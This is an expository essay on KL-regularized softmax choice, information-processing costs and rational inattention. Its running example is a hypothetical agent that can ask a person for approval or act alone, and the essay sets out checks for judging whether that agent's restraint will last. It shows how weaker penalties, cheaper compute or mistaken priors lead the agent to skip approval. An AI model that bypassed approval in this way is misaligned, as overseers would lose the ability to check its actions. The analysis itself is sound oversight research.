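# Softmax and KL-regularized choice read as information-processing cost, and how to judge the caution of such an AI agent

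## The penalized objective and what counts as caution

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice in economics and artificial intelligence. A utility function U assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest average utility over the outcomes that might follow. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) discusses two situations that the theory handles badly. An agent with a huge and unstructured set of options cannot evaluate them all, so it cannot find the best one. An agent that distrusts its own probabilities cannot express that distrust, because the theory compares actions only by their average utility.

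One family of models adds a single term to expected utility theory. The agent still seeks high expected utility, but it incurs a penalty for departing from the policy it would otherwise follow. The penalty restrains the agent somewhat, so it does not simply switch to whatever looks best. How far anyone can rely on that restraint depends on where it comes from, and to find that out we need to examine the objective.

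### The objective

A *policy* π is a probability distribution over the agent's available actions. The *reference policy*, or default, π0 is the distribution that the agent is penalized for leaving. U(a) is the utility of action a, averaged over its possible outcomes if these are uncertain. Ortega and Lee (2014) point out in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that the same scheme covers a sequence of decisions if one treats a complete plan as a single action. For a language model, the "action" is then a whole response.

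The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy lies from the default:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a)·log[π(a)/π0(a)], summed over all actions a.

The KL divergence is the average, under the new policy π, of the logarithm of π/π0, where π0 is the default policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is especially sensitive to actions that are rare under the default, and for this reason Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, regard it as a safety-conscious choice. Raising an action's probability from 50% to 51% gives a divergence of about 0.0002 nats. Raising it from one in a million to 1%, also a shift of about one percentage point, gives about 0.08 nats, roughly 400 times as much.

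The agent chooses π to maximize

J(π) = E_π[U] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π0),

where E_π[U] is expected utility under π. The parameter β is the *inverse temperature*, a name from statistical physics, and 1/β is the *penalty coefficient*, the utility charged per nat of divergence. A large β means a weak penalty. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the letter β for the coefficient itself, so that a large β there means a strong penalty. Anyone who reads a training report should check which convention it follows.

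### Deriving the softmax rule

The agent sets the probabilities π(a) subject to the constraint that they sum to 1. The usual derivation, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) and *EXACT* (2026) both give, attaches a multiplier μ to the constraint and looks for the stationary point of

Σ π(a)·[U(a) − (1/β)·log(π(a)/π0(a))] + μ·(Σ π(a) − 1).

Differentiating with respect to π(a) and setting the result to zero gives

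U(a) − (1/β)·[log(π(a)/π0(a)) + 1] + μ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives log(π(a)/π0(a)) = βU(a) + βμ − 1. The last two terms are the same for every action, so π(a) is proportional to π0(a)·exp(βU(a)). The constraint then fixes the constant:

π_β(a) = π0(a)·exp(βU(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(a)·exp(βU(a)) = E_π0[exp(βU)].

This is the *softmax* rule. If the default is uniform, π0(a) cancels and the ordinary logit rule of economics remains. The objective is strictly concave in π, so the stationary point is the unique maximum.

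A second argument is shorter and yields more. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, expands the divergence between an arbitrary policy π and the softmax policy and finds that it equals log Z − β·J(π). Rearranging,

J(π) = (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π‖π_β).

The second term is never positive and is zero only when π is the softmax policy. The softmax policy is therefore optimal and achieves a value of (1/β)·log E_π0[exp(βU)]. Any other policy's value is lower by the penalty coefficient times its divergence from the softmax policy.

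It is often easiest to work with odds. For any two actions,

π_β(a)/π_β(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)]·exp(β·[U(a) − U(b)]).

The agent takes the odds under the default and multiplies them by an exponential of the utility gap.

As β goes to 0, the penalty dominates, so the policy returns to the default and the value falls to the default's expected utility, E_π0[U]. As β goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes and the value rises to the utility of the best action to which the default gives positive probability. An action with π0(a) = 0 keeps probability zero at every finite β, however high its utility. Exact zeros are unusual in language models, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can still be astronomically small.

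If several actions tie for best, the weak-penalty limit is the default conditioned on those actions. In Dymetman's example, three of five possible outputs are correct, and the base model gives them probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. In the limit these become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions. Ortega, Braun and colleagues give the limit as a uniform distribution over the best actions, which holds when the default is uniform across them.

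### An agent that usually asks

In one example, an agent can either ask a person for approval or act alone. Under the default, it asks 99% and acts alone 1% of the time. Acting alone looks better by 1 unit of utility, so we set U to 1 for acting alone and 0 for asking.

At β = 1 the weights are 0.99 for asking and 0.01 × e ≈ 0.027 for acting alone. They sum to Z ≈ 1.017, so the agent acts alone with probability 0.027/1.017, or about 2.7%. Its expected utility is 0.0267, the penalty subtracts 0.0097, and the resulting value is 0.0170. Staying with the default would give a value of 0.0100. Acting alone every time would give a utility of 1, but the divergence would be log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, leaving a value of −3.6.

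The same agent behaves quite differently under weaker penalties.

| β | Penalty coefficient 1/β | Probability of acting alone | Divergence (nats) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | very large | 1% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4.6 | 0.22 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.04 | all but about 1 in 700 million | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| infinite | 0 | 100% | 4.6 | 1 |

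Most of the change in the agent's behavior occurs within a narrow range of β. The odds of acting alone are exp(β)/99, so they are even at β = log 99 ≈ 4.6, and by β = 10 the agent almost never asks.

### Where the objective is used

In economics, the softmax rule is a standard model of noisy choice among discrete options. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward, a uniform default turns the KL penalty into a bonus for the policy's entropy, or randomness. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the theory for a general default as a straightforward extension of the entropy-regularized theory. Dymetman traces the objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s and dates its adoption for language models to 2019. For language models, the default is usually an earlier version of the model, and the utility is a *proxy reward*, a measured score that may differ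 from what the designers value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is used because a policy that maximized a learned reward alone might exploit the errors in that reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that the same objective covers training on human preferences and training on automatically checked answers. The two differ only in the source of the reward, although practical algorithms optimize approximations to the objective.

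The coefficients in current use are small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for training on checked answers and treats a coefficient of 1 as a strong stress test. When a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards differ by 1 unit, as in the example, so the row for β = 25 is closer to ordinary practice than the row for β = 1. The comparison is rough because it assumes training reaches the exact optimum. Dymetman argues that it often does not, and that when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution, weakening the penalty tends to push the network towards a handful of high-scoring outputs.

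Even so, small coefficients have measurable effects. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in mathematical training, with a frozen copy of the base model as the default. Among the nonzero coefficients, larger ones better preserved the model's performance on held-out text from an earlier phase of training.

One also cannot assume that a penalty is present. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models had one. But *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works from 2025 that report better performance without it, and Dymetman cites others that recommend dropping it as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning.

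### Caution and pessimism

*Caution* here means how little probability the agent moves from its default towards actions that merely look better. In the example at β = 1, the agent moves 1.7 percentage points of probability towards acting alone, whereas an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would move 99. *Pessimism* means valuing an action as if bad states were more likely than the agent's best estimate suggests.

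The literature distinguishes these terms less strictly. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) uses "caution" for a class of penalties on the long-run distribution of an agent's states and actions. These include KL divergence from a distribution learned from demonstrations, but also the variance of the reward and the worst exposure to a set of danger areas.

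In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) start from pessimism, which can produce behaviour that an observer would call cautious. Their agent collects the most probable models of the world until their total probability reaches a fixed level, say 95%, and then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. They prove that, under an assumption about the models the agent considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability not cause events of a kind that has never happened before. The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a human, when it estimates that the mentor's policy would earn sufficiently more reward than its own would in the worst case.

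The two properties are nevertheless distinct, as a small extension of the example shows. Suppose acting alone normally yields 4 units but yields −2 if the task contains a hidden trap, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. The average is still 1. The KL-penalized agent uses only this average, so at β = 1 it still acts alone 2.7% of the time. A pessimistic agent that has no default and raises the weight of the trap to three quarters values acting alone at −0.5 and always asks.

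If the default is reversed, so that the agent acts alone 99% of the time, the pessimist still always asks. The KL-penalized agent acts alone 99.6% of the time and still counts as cautious by the definition above, because it has barely moved from the default. Caution in this sense is relative to a default, which may itself be unsafe. It also doesn't distinguish good departures from bad ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyzes training with faulty checkers, notes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

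One agent can be both pessimistic and cautious. In *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, Gu, He and colleagues (2025) evaluate each policy under the worst dynamics within a set radius of a nominal model and also apply a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. The radius controls the pessimism and the penalty coefficient controls the caution. Either can be set to zero without affecting the other, so pessimism and caution are separate properties.

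### The judge's task

Suppose an agent of this kind asks for approval 97.3% of the time. That frequency alone is little help in deciding how far to trust it, because agents can ask that often for different reasons. The agent in the example rates acting alone as better than asking, but a penalty on each nat of divergence keeps its policy near a default that rarely acts alone. It would largely stop asking if the penalty coefficient fell from 1 to 0.1. An agent with β = 1 and an even split as its default would ask just as often if it rated acting alone as 3.6 units worse than asking.

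The judge's task is therefore to find out what the restraint rests on and what would remove it. Theorists have read the penalty both as the cost of working out what to do and as protection against an imaginary adversary, and the two readings suggest different answers. After deriving them, one can put the agent through seven checks, in this order:

1. Stakes: multiply all utilities by a common factor and see whether the agent still keeps to its default.
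2. Compute: give the agent more computing power and see whether its restraint weakens.
3. List of actions: split or relabel an option and see whether the choice probabilities shift.
4. Purpose of the randomness: ask whether the agent gains anything by being unpredictable.
5. Choice data: compare the agent's recorded choices with what each reading predicts.
6. Default: examine which actions the default allows, and how often.
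7. Divergence: establish whether the penalty is KL or some other measure of distance.

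## Reading the penalty as the cost of working out what to do

Someone with savings to invest can read up on several funds and ask at the bank, but the search takes time, and the investor misses out on returns in the meantime. At some point it is better to settle for a decent fund than to keep looking for the best one. Ortega and Braun (2011) use this example in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* to introduce their version of bounded rationality, the study of decisions made with limited time, memory and computing power. For them, the default π0 is what the agent would do without further thought, π is what it does after thinking, and the KL term is a penalty for the thinking that takes it from π0 to π.

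### From choice probabilities to utility

Ortega and Braun begin with the agent's choice probabilities. If the agent picks one thing more often than another, they take it to be more desirable to that agent. They then ask what a measure of desirability must look like. Let u(A|B) be the *utility gain* from bringing about A when B already holds. They lay down three axioms:

1. The gain is a real number that depends only on the probability P(A|B).
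2. Gains add up. The gain from A and B together is the gain from A plus the gain from B once A holds.
3. The gain is larger for more probable events.

Only a logarithm satisfies all three, so u(A|B) = (1/β)·log P(A|B) for some positive constant β. An earlier paper, *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010), gives the proof, which resembles Claude Shannon's derivation of entropy. Let f(p) be the gain from an event of probability p. A run of n events, each with probability p given the ones before it, has joint probability pⁿ, so additivity requires f(pⁿ) = n·f(p). For any other probability q, there is a whole number m for which pⁿ lies between q^m and q^(m+1). Because f increases with probability, both f(p)/f(q) and log p/log q must lie between m/n and (m+1)/n. This interval shrinks to a point as n grows, so the two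 ratios are equal and f is a multiple of the logarithm.

The logarithmic law implies that an agent with default π0 behaves as if each action already had utility (1/β)·log π0(a), up to a constant. If a new task adds utility U(a), the total is U(a) + (1/β)·log π0(a), and converting that total back into probabilities gives the softmax rule. Ortega and Braun show that an agent following this rule maximizes the penalized objective J. They call J a difference in "free utility", after free energy in thermodynamics, and the later literature calls it the free-energy objective.

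At β = 1, the earlier agent's default of asking for approval 99% of the time amounts to a standing preference of log 99 ≈ 4.6 units for asking. The task adds 1 unit to acting alone, which leaves 3.6 units in favour of asking, or odds of about 36 to 1. The agent therefore asks 97.3% of the time, as before.

The example also shows that the axioms are questionable, because they turn every habit into a preference. A language model may ask for approval often because people in its training text often did, and that frequency is not evidence that asking is desirable. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) avoids the assumption by treating utility and probability as independent quantities that are strictly related only in the optimal policy.

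### Deliberation as a narrowing search

In 2015 Ortega and colleagues derived the same objective from axioms about effort. Their agent searches by drawing points at random from a set B until it hits a target A inside B. The effort must be a continuous, decreasing function of the probability of a hit, and when the agent narrows its search in stages, the efforts of the stages must add up to the total. Again, only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the effort is −(1/β)·log P(A|B).

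To apply this to choice, imagine a large set of equally likely possibilities, each of which leads to some action. Before the agent thinks, an action's share of the set is its default probability. Thinking rules out some possibilities, and an action's share of the survivors is its new probability. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, gives a short version of the derivation that follows. For any action, the fraction of its possibilities that survives equals the overall surviving fraction times π(a)/π0(a). Taking logarithms and averaging over the new policy gives

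total effort = average effort specific to each action + (1/β)·KL(π‖π0).

Ortega calls the last term a "choice tax".

Suppose there are 10,000 possibilities, of which 9,900 lead the agent to ask and 100 lead it to act alone. To reach the softmax policy for β = 1, the agent must keep all 100 possibilities that lead to acting alone and a fraction 1/e of those that lead to asking, or 3,642. Acting alone then accounts for 100 of the remaining 3,742 possibilities, or 2.7%. The total effort of narrowing 10,000 possibilities to 3,742 is −log 0.3742, or 0.983. The effort specific to asking is 1 and the effort specific to acting alone is 0, which averages 0.973 under the new policy. The remaining 0.010 is the KL term.

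This identity becomes a theory of choice once Ortega and colleagues define an action's utility as a constant minus the effort specific to that action. With a constant of 1, asking gets utility 0 and acting alone gets utility 1, as in the example. In practice, an agent's utilities come from elsewhere, such as a reward model, and the axioms don't guarantee that they measure search effort. Ortega's note openly replaces the action-specific efforts with arbitrary numbers. Its conclusion that the tax is unavoidable therefore holds for efforts that obey the axioms, and an actual computer program may not obey them. Even within the model, the KL term is only about 1% of the total effort in this example, because the definition moves the rest into the utilities.

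### An agent that runs out of time

Ortega and colleagues argue that having the agent weigh the benefit of further thought against its cost cannot be a general solution. An agent that maximizes U − C, where C is the cost of evaluating a policy, faces another optimization problem, usually harder than the original. Solving that problem has its own cost, which the agent would also have to weigh, and so on without end. They conclude that no agent can fully account for its own cost of deliberation, although it may still reason about part of it.

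Their alternative is an agent that tries only to maximize U. At some unpredictable point it runs out of resources and must commit to the best policy it has so far. An observer who sees only the result can describe it as the solution to U − C, as if the agent had deliberately traded utility against effort. Formally, the agent produces a series of answers to problems with different penalties, and nature determines the penalty at which the series stops, which the agent doesn't know in advance. This resembles an "anytime" algorithm, which has some answer ready whenever a user interrupts it.

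If the account fits a particular agent, the agent is restrained because its deliberation was limited, not because it values restraint. With longer deliberation, the agent that asks 97.3% of the time would have moved further from its default of asking and closer to acting alone.

However, this account doesn't explain why an interrupted computation would stop at a softmax policy, since only some computations pass through such policies. Gottwald and Braun partly address this problem by proving that the softmax policies for steadily rising β form a valid decision process, in which each policy is a more decided version of the one before and makes the best trade-off between utility and KL at its own β. An ideal deliberator could therefore follow this path and stop anywhere on it, but only empirical tests can show whether a given program does.

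The story also fits poorly when a developer puts the penalty into the training objective. The training algorithm then estimates the divergence and subtracts it from the reward by design. If the algorithm reaches the optimum of J, the model stays near its default even though nobody interrupted anything.

### The effort of carrying out a choice

An agent may know which action is best and still find it hard to perform reliably. In *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, Mattsson and Weibull (2000) model a decision maker who must make an effort to avoid mistakes when implementing a desired outcome. The decision maker's objective is the utility of the outcome minus the disutility of this effort. Mattsson and Weibull characterize a particular disutility function by axioms and derive the logit rule from it. Models of this kind are usually named for "control costs", a term listed among the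 keywords of the published version, *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2002).

Gottwald and Braun describe an approach in which two axioms together single out KL divergence as the disutility of controlling a decision. The first axiom is that, when options are equally likely, disutility increases if the decision leaves fewer options or starts with more of them. The second is that the total disutility stays the same however the decision is divided into steps.

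In the running example, a control-cost agent already knows that acting alone is worth 1 unit more than asking. Habit or noise pulls it towards asking, and it incurs a penalty for resisting. At β = 1, it is worth resisting only enough to raise the probability of acting alone from 1% to 2.7%. The formula is the same as for costly deliberation, but the remedy is different. More thinking time would not help this agent, because it already knows which option is better, but finer control over its actions would.

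Engineers use a related model called KL-control, in which a controller incurs a penalty for pushing a system away from how it would move if left alone. Ortega and colleagues point out that the randomness in KL-control comes from the environment, whereas in their own theory it comes from the agent's limited capacity. Economists have also applied a KL penalty to looking through a list of options. In *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025), an agent incurs one penalty for what it learns about the state of the world and another when its average choice departs from a fixed distribution.

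### Breaking a computation into elementary steps

The derivations so far assume a particular kind of search or a particular cost. Gottwald and Braun look for what all decision processes have in common. They start by observing that deciding means becoming less uncertain about what to do, and they break the process into the smallest possible steps.

With a uniform default, an *elementary computation* moves a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. This is the reverse of the transfer from rich to poor that economists use to define a reduction in inequality. With any other default, an elementary computation moves probability from an option with a lower ratio π(a)/π0(a) to one with a higher ratio. A *cost function* is any measure that is zero at the default and rises with every elementary computation. KL and many other divergences meet this definition.

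These steps do not rank every pair of policies. For example, with three options and a uniform default, no series of elementary computations leads from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) or back, even if the options are relabelled. The first policy puts more probability on its most likely option, but the second puts less on its least likely option. Different cost functions can therefore rank the two policies differently. KL gives the first a higher cost, at 0.059 nats against 0.044. The sum of 1/π(a)², minus its value of 27 at the default, also satisfies the definition, but gives the second a higher cost, at 10.5 against 9.

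Gottwald and Braun find that KL is the only cost function, up to a constant factor, that gives the same total however one groups the options into stages. With the other divergences they study, splitting a decision into well-chosen stages can give a lower total than making it directly. They suggest that KL might therefore represent a minimum cost that no strategy can avoid. They leave open under what conditions every cost function would contain such a minimum.

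The framework also covers agents that face a limit on effort instead of a price. An author may improve an article until the deadline, and a student may do just enough work to pass. In the *price form* used so far, each nat subtracts 1/β from the agent's objective. In the *budget form*, the agent maximizes expected utility subject to a cap on total nats. For a fixed problem, the two forms give the same policies. In the running example, a cap of 0.0097 nats has the same effect as a coefficient of 1. Under a cap, however, 1/β is the extra utility the agent would get per additional nat, so it depends on the problem rather than being set in advance.

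### Does KL measure computing effort?

An agent may lack the time, memory, energy or data to deliberate fully. Ortega and colleagues' central assumption is that a single parameter can summarize all these constraints. If that is right, the KL penalty can stand in for whichever resource is scarce.

There is a reasonable case for this reading. An agent that moves far from its default in a way that suits the situation must have got the necessary information from somewhere, and processing information uses resources. Ortega and Braun illustrate this with a gas particle in a box, whose position serves as a memory. Halving the volume available to the particle gains one bit and takes work equal to kT·log 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Each further halving gains another bit and takes the same work, so in this idealized device the energy used is exactly proportional to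 the information gained.

A theorem by Gottwald and Braun further supports the assumption. If an agent follows the softmax rule, raising β increases its cost under every cost function in their framework, unless all actions have equal utility. So an agent with a larger β has done more to reduce its uncertainty, whether we measure that with KL or another of these cost functions.

The theorem does not connect any of the measures to running time. Suppose an agent must find one item among 1,024. If the list is sorted, it can halve the remaining options at each step and finish in 10 comparisons. If it checks the items one by one, it needs about 500 comparisons on average. Both searches start from the same uniform distribution and end in certainty, so both have a divergence of log 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats. Gottwald and Braun use the same two search methods to show that the cost of reducing uncertainty depends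 on the process.

Even for the random search on which Ortega and colleagues base their axioms, the effort measure is the logarithm of the expected number of draws. A one-in-a-million target takes a thousand times as many draws as a one-in-a-thousand target, but the measure only doubles, so it is a poor guide to total effort when every draw takes the same amount of work.

A more serious problem is that a long computation can end at the default. Suppose the default asks for approval with probability 0.99. If an agent spends an hour checking whether it can safely act alone, decides that it cannot, and asks for approval with certainty, its divergence from the default is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A one-line program that always acts alone needs almost no computation but has a divergence of 4.6 nats. Language models have a milder form of the same problem. For a given length of text, a model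 does roughly the same arithmetic to produce its next word whether that word is typical of the default or very unusual.

Averaging the divergence over all the situations the agent might have faced gives a sensible measure of how much its choice depends on what it finds, but not of how long it spends checking. A defender could argue for using this average, saying the hour of checking was worthwhile because it could have ended differently. Suppose the check favours acting alone in 1% of cases and asking in the other 99%, and the agent always follows the result. The average divergence is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.6 ≈ 0.056 nats, whether each check takes an hour or a second.

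Ortega and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between their information constraints and the usual measures of time and memory is unknown. I think this rules out treating KL as a measure of computing time in general. KL still measures how far deliberation has changed the agent's choice, and experiments on a particular program can show whether that change grows with computing time.

### What the penalty coefficient may be

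A judge who knows that 1/β equals 0.1 still needs to know where the number came from. It may be the actual cost of processing each nat of information. In Ortega and Braun's gas example, the conversion factor between information and work depends on the device's temperature, and one could measure it without observing any choices. One can recognize such a 1/β because it changes with the cost of the resource. If better hardware halves the cost of each nat, 1/β halves too, and the agent moves further from its default even though nobody decided that it should.

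For a fine-tuned language model, a developer usually sets 1/β in the training configuration, and it stays the same when computing becomes cheaper. The developer may have chosen the value to prevent the model from exploiting errors in the reward, or because it worked well in earlier runs. To judge whether the restraint will last, one should ask who can change the setting and why they might.

An analyst obtains a fitted value by assuming the softmax rule and choosing the β that best matches the agent's recorded choices. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, shows how, under suitable axioms, choices can reveal both an error-prone decision maker's true preferences and how likely each option is to be chosen. The logit model is the case in that framework where a measure of error-proneness is constant. One can recognize a fitted value because it depends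 on the analyst's scale for utility. If the default is known, acting alone 2.7% of the time implies that β times the utility gap is 1, which fits a gap of 1 with β = 1 and a gap of 10 with β = 0.1 equally well.

A good fit doesn't identify the mechanism either. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) compare a model of imprecise choice based on the cost of processing information with one based on brain activity and one based on a rule for choice probabilities. They prove that behaviour that fits any one of these models fits all three. A fitted β can therefore summarize an agent's past choices accurately even if the agent has no information-processing cost, and it doesn't guarantee that those choices would stay the same if computing became cheaper.

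## Rational inattention: when the agent pays to learn and chooses its own default

So far the default has been something the agent starts with, such as a habit or an earlier version of a model. In rational inattention, an economic theory of costly information, the agent chooses its default as part of its own optimization. Such an agent can follow the same softmax formula and still lose its caution under conditions that would make an agent with a fixed default more careful.

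The theory of *rational inattention* goes back to the economist Christopher Sims. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), an agent's actions depend on its observations only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity, which limits how much information gets through. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) explains that Sims wanted to account for why economic behaviour is sluggish. Someone with the whole internet at hand reads very little of it, but chooses what to read. Most other theories of information gathering let the agent acquire only one kind of signal, such as a measurement whose precision it can choose. A rationally inattentive agent can design any signal, subject to a cost for the information the signal provides.

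### The model

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply this idea to a choice among N actions. The state v is a list of payoffs, with v_i the payoff of action i. The agent does not know the state but has a prior belief G about it. It proceeds in two stages:

1. It chooses a signal, by deciding how likely each possible message is in each state.
2. It sees the message, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

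The cost of the signal depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Entropy, −Σ p·log p, measures the uncertainty of a belief, and the cost is λ times the expected fall in entropy from the agent's prior to its updated belief. This expected fall is the *mutual information* between signal and state. One justification for this cost is that if an agent learns by asking well-chosen yes-or-no questions, each at a fixed cost, its total cost is roughly proportional to mutual information.

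Matějka and McKay thus use the price form, whereas Sims originally used the budget form.

### From signals to choice probabilities

The agent could choose among many signals, but Matějka and McKay show that it never needs one with more than one message per action. Suppose two different messages both lead the agent to ask for approval. If it merged them, asking would still be the best response, so its expected payoff would stay the same. But it would learn less, which would lower its information cost. An optimal signal therefore contains no such pairs, and each message amounts to a recommendation of one action.

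We can now drop the signals and work with P_i(v), the probability of taking action i in state v. Let P0_i be the average of P_i(v) over the prior. The agent maximizes

E[Σ P_i(v)·v_i] − λ·I, where I = E[KL(P(v)‖P0)]

and E is the average over states. The mutual information I is thus an average KL divergence, measured from the agent's own average behaviour. The agent that spent an hour checking whether it could safely act alone was a case of this. Its average behaviour happened to match its default, so its 0.056 nats were the mutual information between its action and what it found.

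The theorem follows in a few lines from the earlier result on the softmax rule. For any fixed distribution q over actions,

E[KL(P(v)‖q)] = I + KL(P0‖q).

The last term is never negative, so mutual information is the smallest average divergence from any single distribution, and q = P0 attains it. The agent's problem is therefore the same as choosing P and q together to maximize E[Σ P_i(v)·v_i] − λ·E[KL(P(v)‖q)]. For a given q, this splits into a separate problem for each state, and each one is the penalized objective with default q and penalty coefficient λ. The solution is the softmax rule. For a given P, the best q is P0. Putting the two together gives Matějka and McKay's theorem:

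P_i(v) = P0_i·exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P0_j·exp(v_j/λ).

Engh (2026) reaches the same results through the mathematics of optimal transport and extends them from finite lists to arbitrary sets of actions.

The formula is not yet a full solution, because P0 is part of the agent's strategy. Substituting the softmax rule back into the objective shows that P0 maximizes

E[λ·log Σ_j P0_j·exp(v_j/λ)].

This is the value (1/β)·log Z from the fixed-default problem, averaged over states. A rationally inattentive agent behaves as if it could choose any default without penalty, as long as it uses the same one in every state.

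In KL-regularized fine-tuning, by contrast, the developer supplies the default before training starts. This default is a frozen language model, so it varies with the prompt. The new policy is therefore not penalized for using what the frozen model already infers from the prompt, whereas the rationally inattentive agent is penalized for using any information beyond its prior.

### Ordinary logit and ignored actions

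If the agent cannot tell the actions apart before it starts learning, meaning that its prior stays the same under any permutation of the payoffs, then P0 is uniform and the rule becomes ordinary logit. If this symmetry holds, the prior's shape does not affect the choice probabilities.

An insurance example from *Inattention to States and Characteristics* has a similar symmetry. A household is equally likely to be at high or low risk and gains 1 unit if its level of cover matches its risk. It chooses each level half the time on average, and at λ = 1 it chooses the matching one with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. An agent with a fixed, even default would choose with the same probabilities, so an observer could not tell from an agent's choices in this problem which kind of default it had.

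When the actions look different beforehand, some of them may drop out altogether. Matějka and McKay's formula does not identify which, because it also holds for a policy that always takes the same action, whatever that action is. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, supply the missing condition. For each action a, compute

E[exp(v_a/λ) / Σ_j P0_j·exp(v_j/λ)].

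At the optimum, this equals 1 for every action the agent uses and is at most 1 for every action it never uses. Marketing researchers call the set of actions the agent uses a *consideration set*.

In one of their examples, a consumer chooses among ten goods, one of which yields 1 unit more than the others. Each good is 0.8 times as likely to be the best one as the good before it. At λ = 1 the consumer considers only the first three. The fourth has a more than 11% chance of being the best, but the consumer never buys it, even when it is the best. Whichever of the three the consumer buys is the best only about 31% of the time. In *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, Jung, Kim and colleagues likewise find that a limit on Shannon capacity leads agents to use a discrete set of actions even when a continuum is available.

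A KL-penalized agent with a fixed default cannot ignore an action in this way unless the default already rules it out.

### Two agents facing the same trap

The agent in the earlier example can ask for approval, for a payoff of 0, or act alone, for a payoff of 4 normally and −2 if the task contains a hidden trap. Half of the tasks contain traps. The earlier KL-penalized agent could not investigate, so it used the average payoff of 1 for acting alone and did so 2.7% of the time. Now suppose the agent can fit its choice to whether a trap is present, but each nat of information it uses reduces its payoff by λ = 1.

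With two actions and two states, the condition above has an exact solution. If acting alone gains g with probability p and otherwise loses l, its average probability is

P0(alone) = p/(1 − exp(−l/λ)) − (1 − p)/(exp(g/λ) − 1),

cut off at 0 and 1. Here that gives 0.578 − 0.009, or 56.9%. The softmax rule then says that the agent acts alone 98.6% of the time when there is no trap and 15.2% of the time when there is one. It uses 0.43 nats of information, earns 1.82 units on average and keeps 1.39 after paying. Always acting alone would have given it 1.

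A fixed-default agent with the same penalty per nat and a default of asking 99% of the time acts without asking in 35.5% of the safe cases and 0.14% of the trapped ones. It uses more nats, 0.50 on average, but gains less from them. By the identity above, 0.36 nats go to moving its average behaviour away from the default, and only 0.14 to telling traps from safe tasks. Its net value is 0.21.

As before, the fixed default amounts to a standing preference of 4.6 units for asking, whereas the chosen default amounts to a preference of about 0.28 units for acting alone.

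The gap between the two agents widens or reverses as conditions change. The table gives the probability of acting alone.

| Chance of a trap | Price λ | Chosen default, no trap | Chosen default, trap | Fixed default, no trap | Fixed default, trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 99.97% | 1.9% | 96.8% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 1 | 98.6% | 15.2% | 35.5% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 5 | 100% | 100% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
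| 10% | 1 | 100% | 100% | 35.5% | 0.14% |
| 99% | 1 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% | 0.14% |

A higher penalty makes the fixed-default agent ask more often but the rationally inattentive agent ask less often. Above a penalty of about 4.2, the rationally inattentive agent gains too little from checking for traps to justify the penalty, so it does what looks best on average, which is to act alone every time. Raising the penalty above that level to make the agent more careful would therefore stop it from asking at all.

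The rationally inattentive agent also responds to how common traps are. If fewer than about 13% of tasks contain a trap, it stops checking and falls into every one. If more than about 98% do, it never acts alone. The fixed-default agent's behavior in a given state doesn't depend on how rare that state is.

Raising the information cost λ does not always make an agent bolder, either. Caplin and colleagues give an example with one safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. At λ = 1 the agent uses all six options, and it takes the safe one mainly when every risky option is bad. At λ = 2 identifying that case is no longer worth the information cost, so the agent never chooses the safe option. At λ = 20 it uses the safe option again, this time to reduce how much it has to learn, and at λ = 30 it chooses nothing else. The safe option in this example has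 a higher expected payoff than any risky one, so an agent that learns nothing chooses it.

All of this depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that a wrong prior can do more damage than it otherwise would because it also misdirects attention. An agent that wrongly thinks only 10% of tasks contain a trap will not look for the evidence that could correct this belief.

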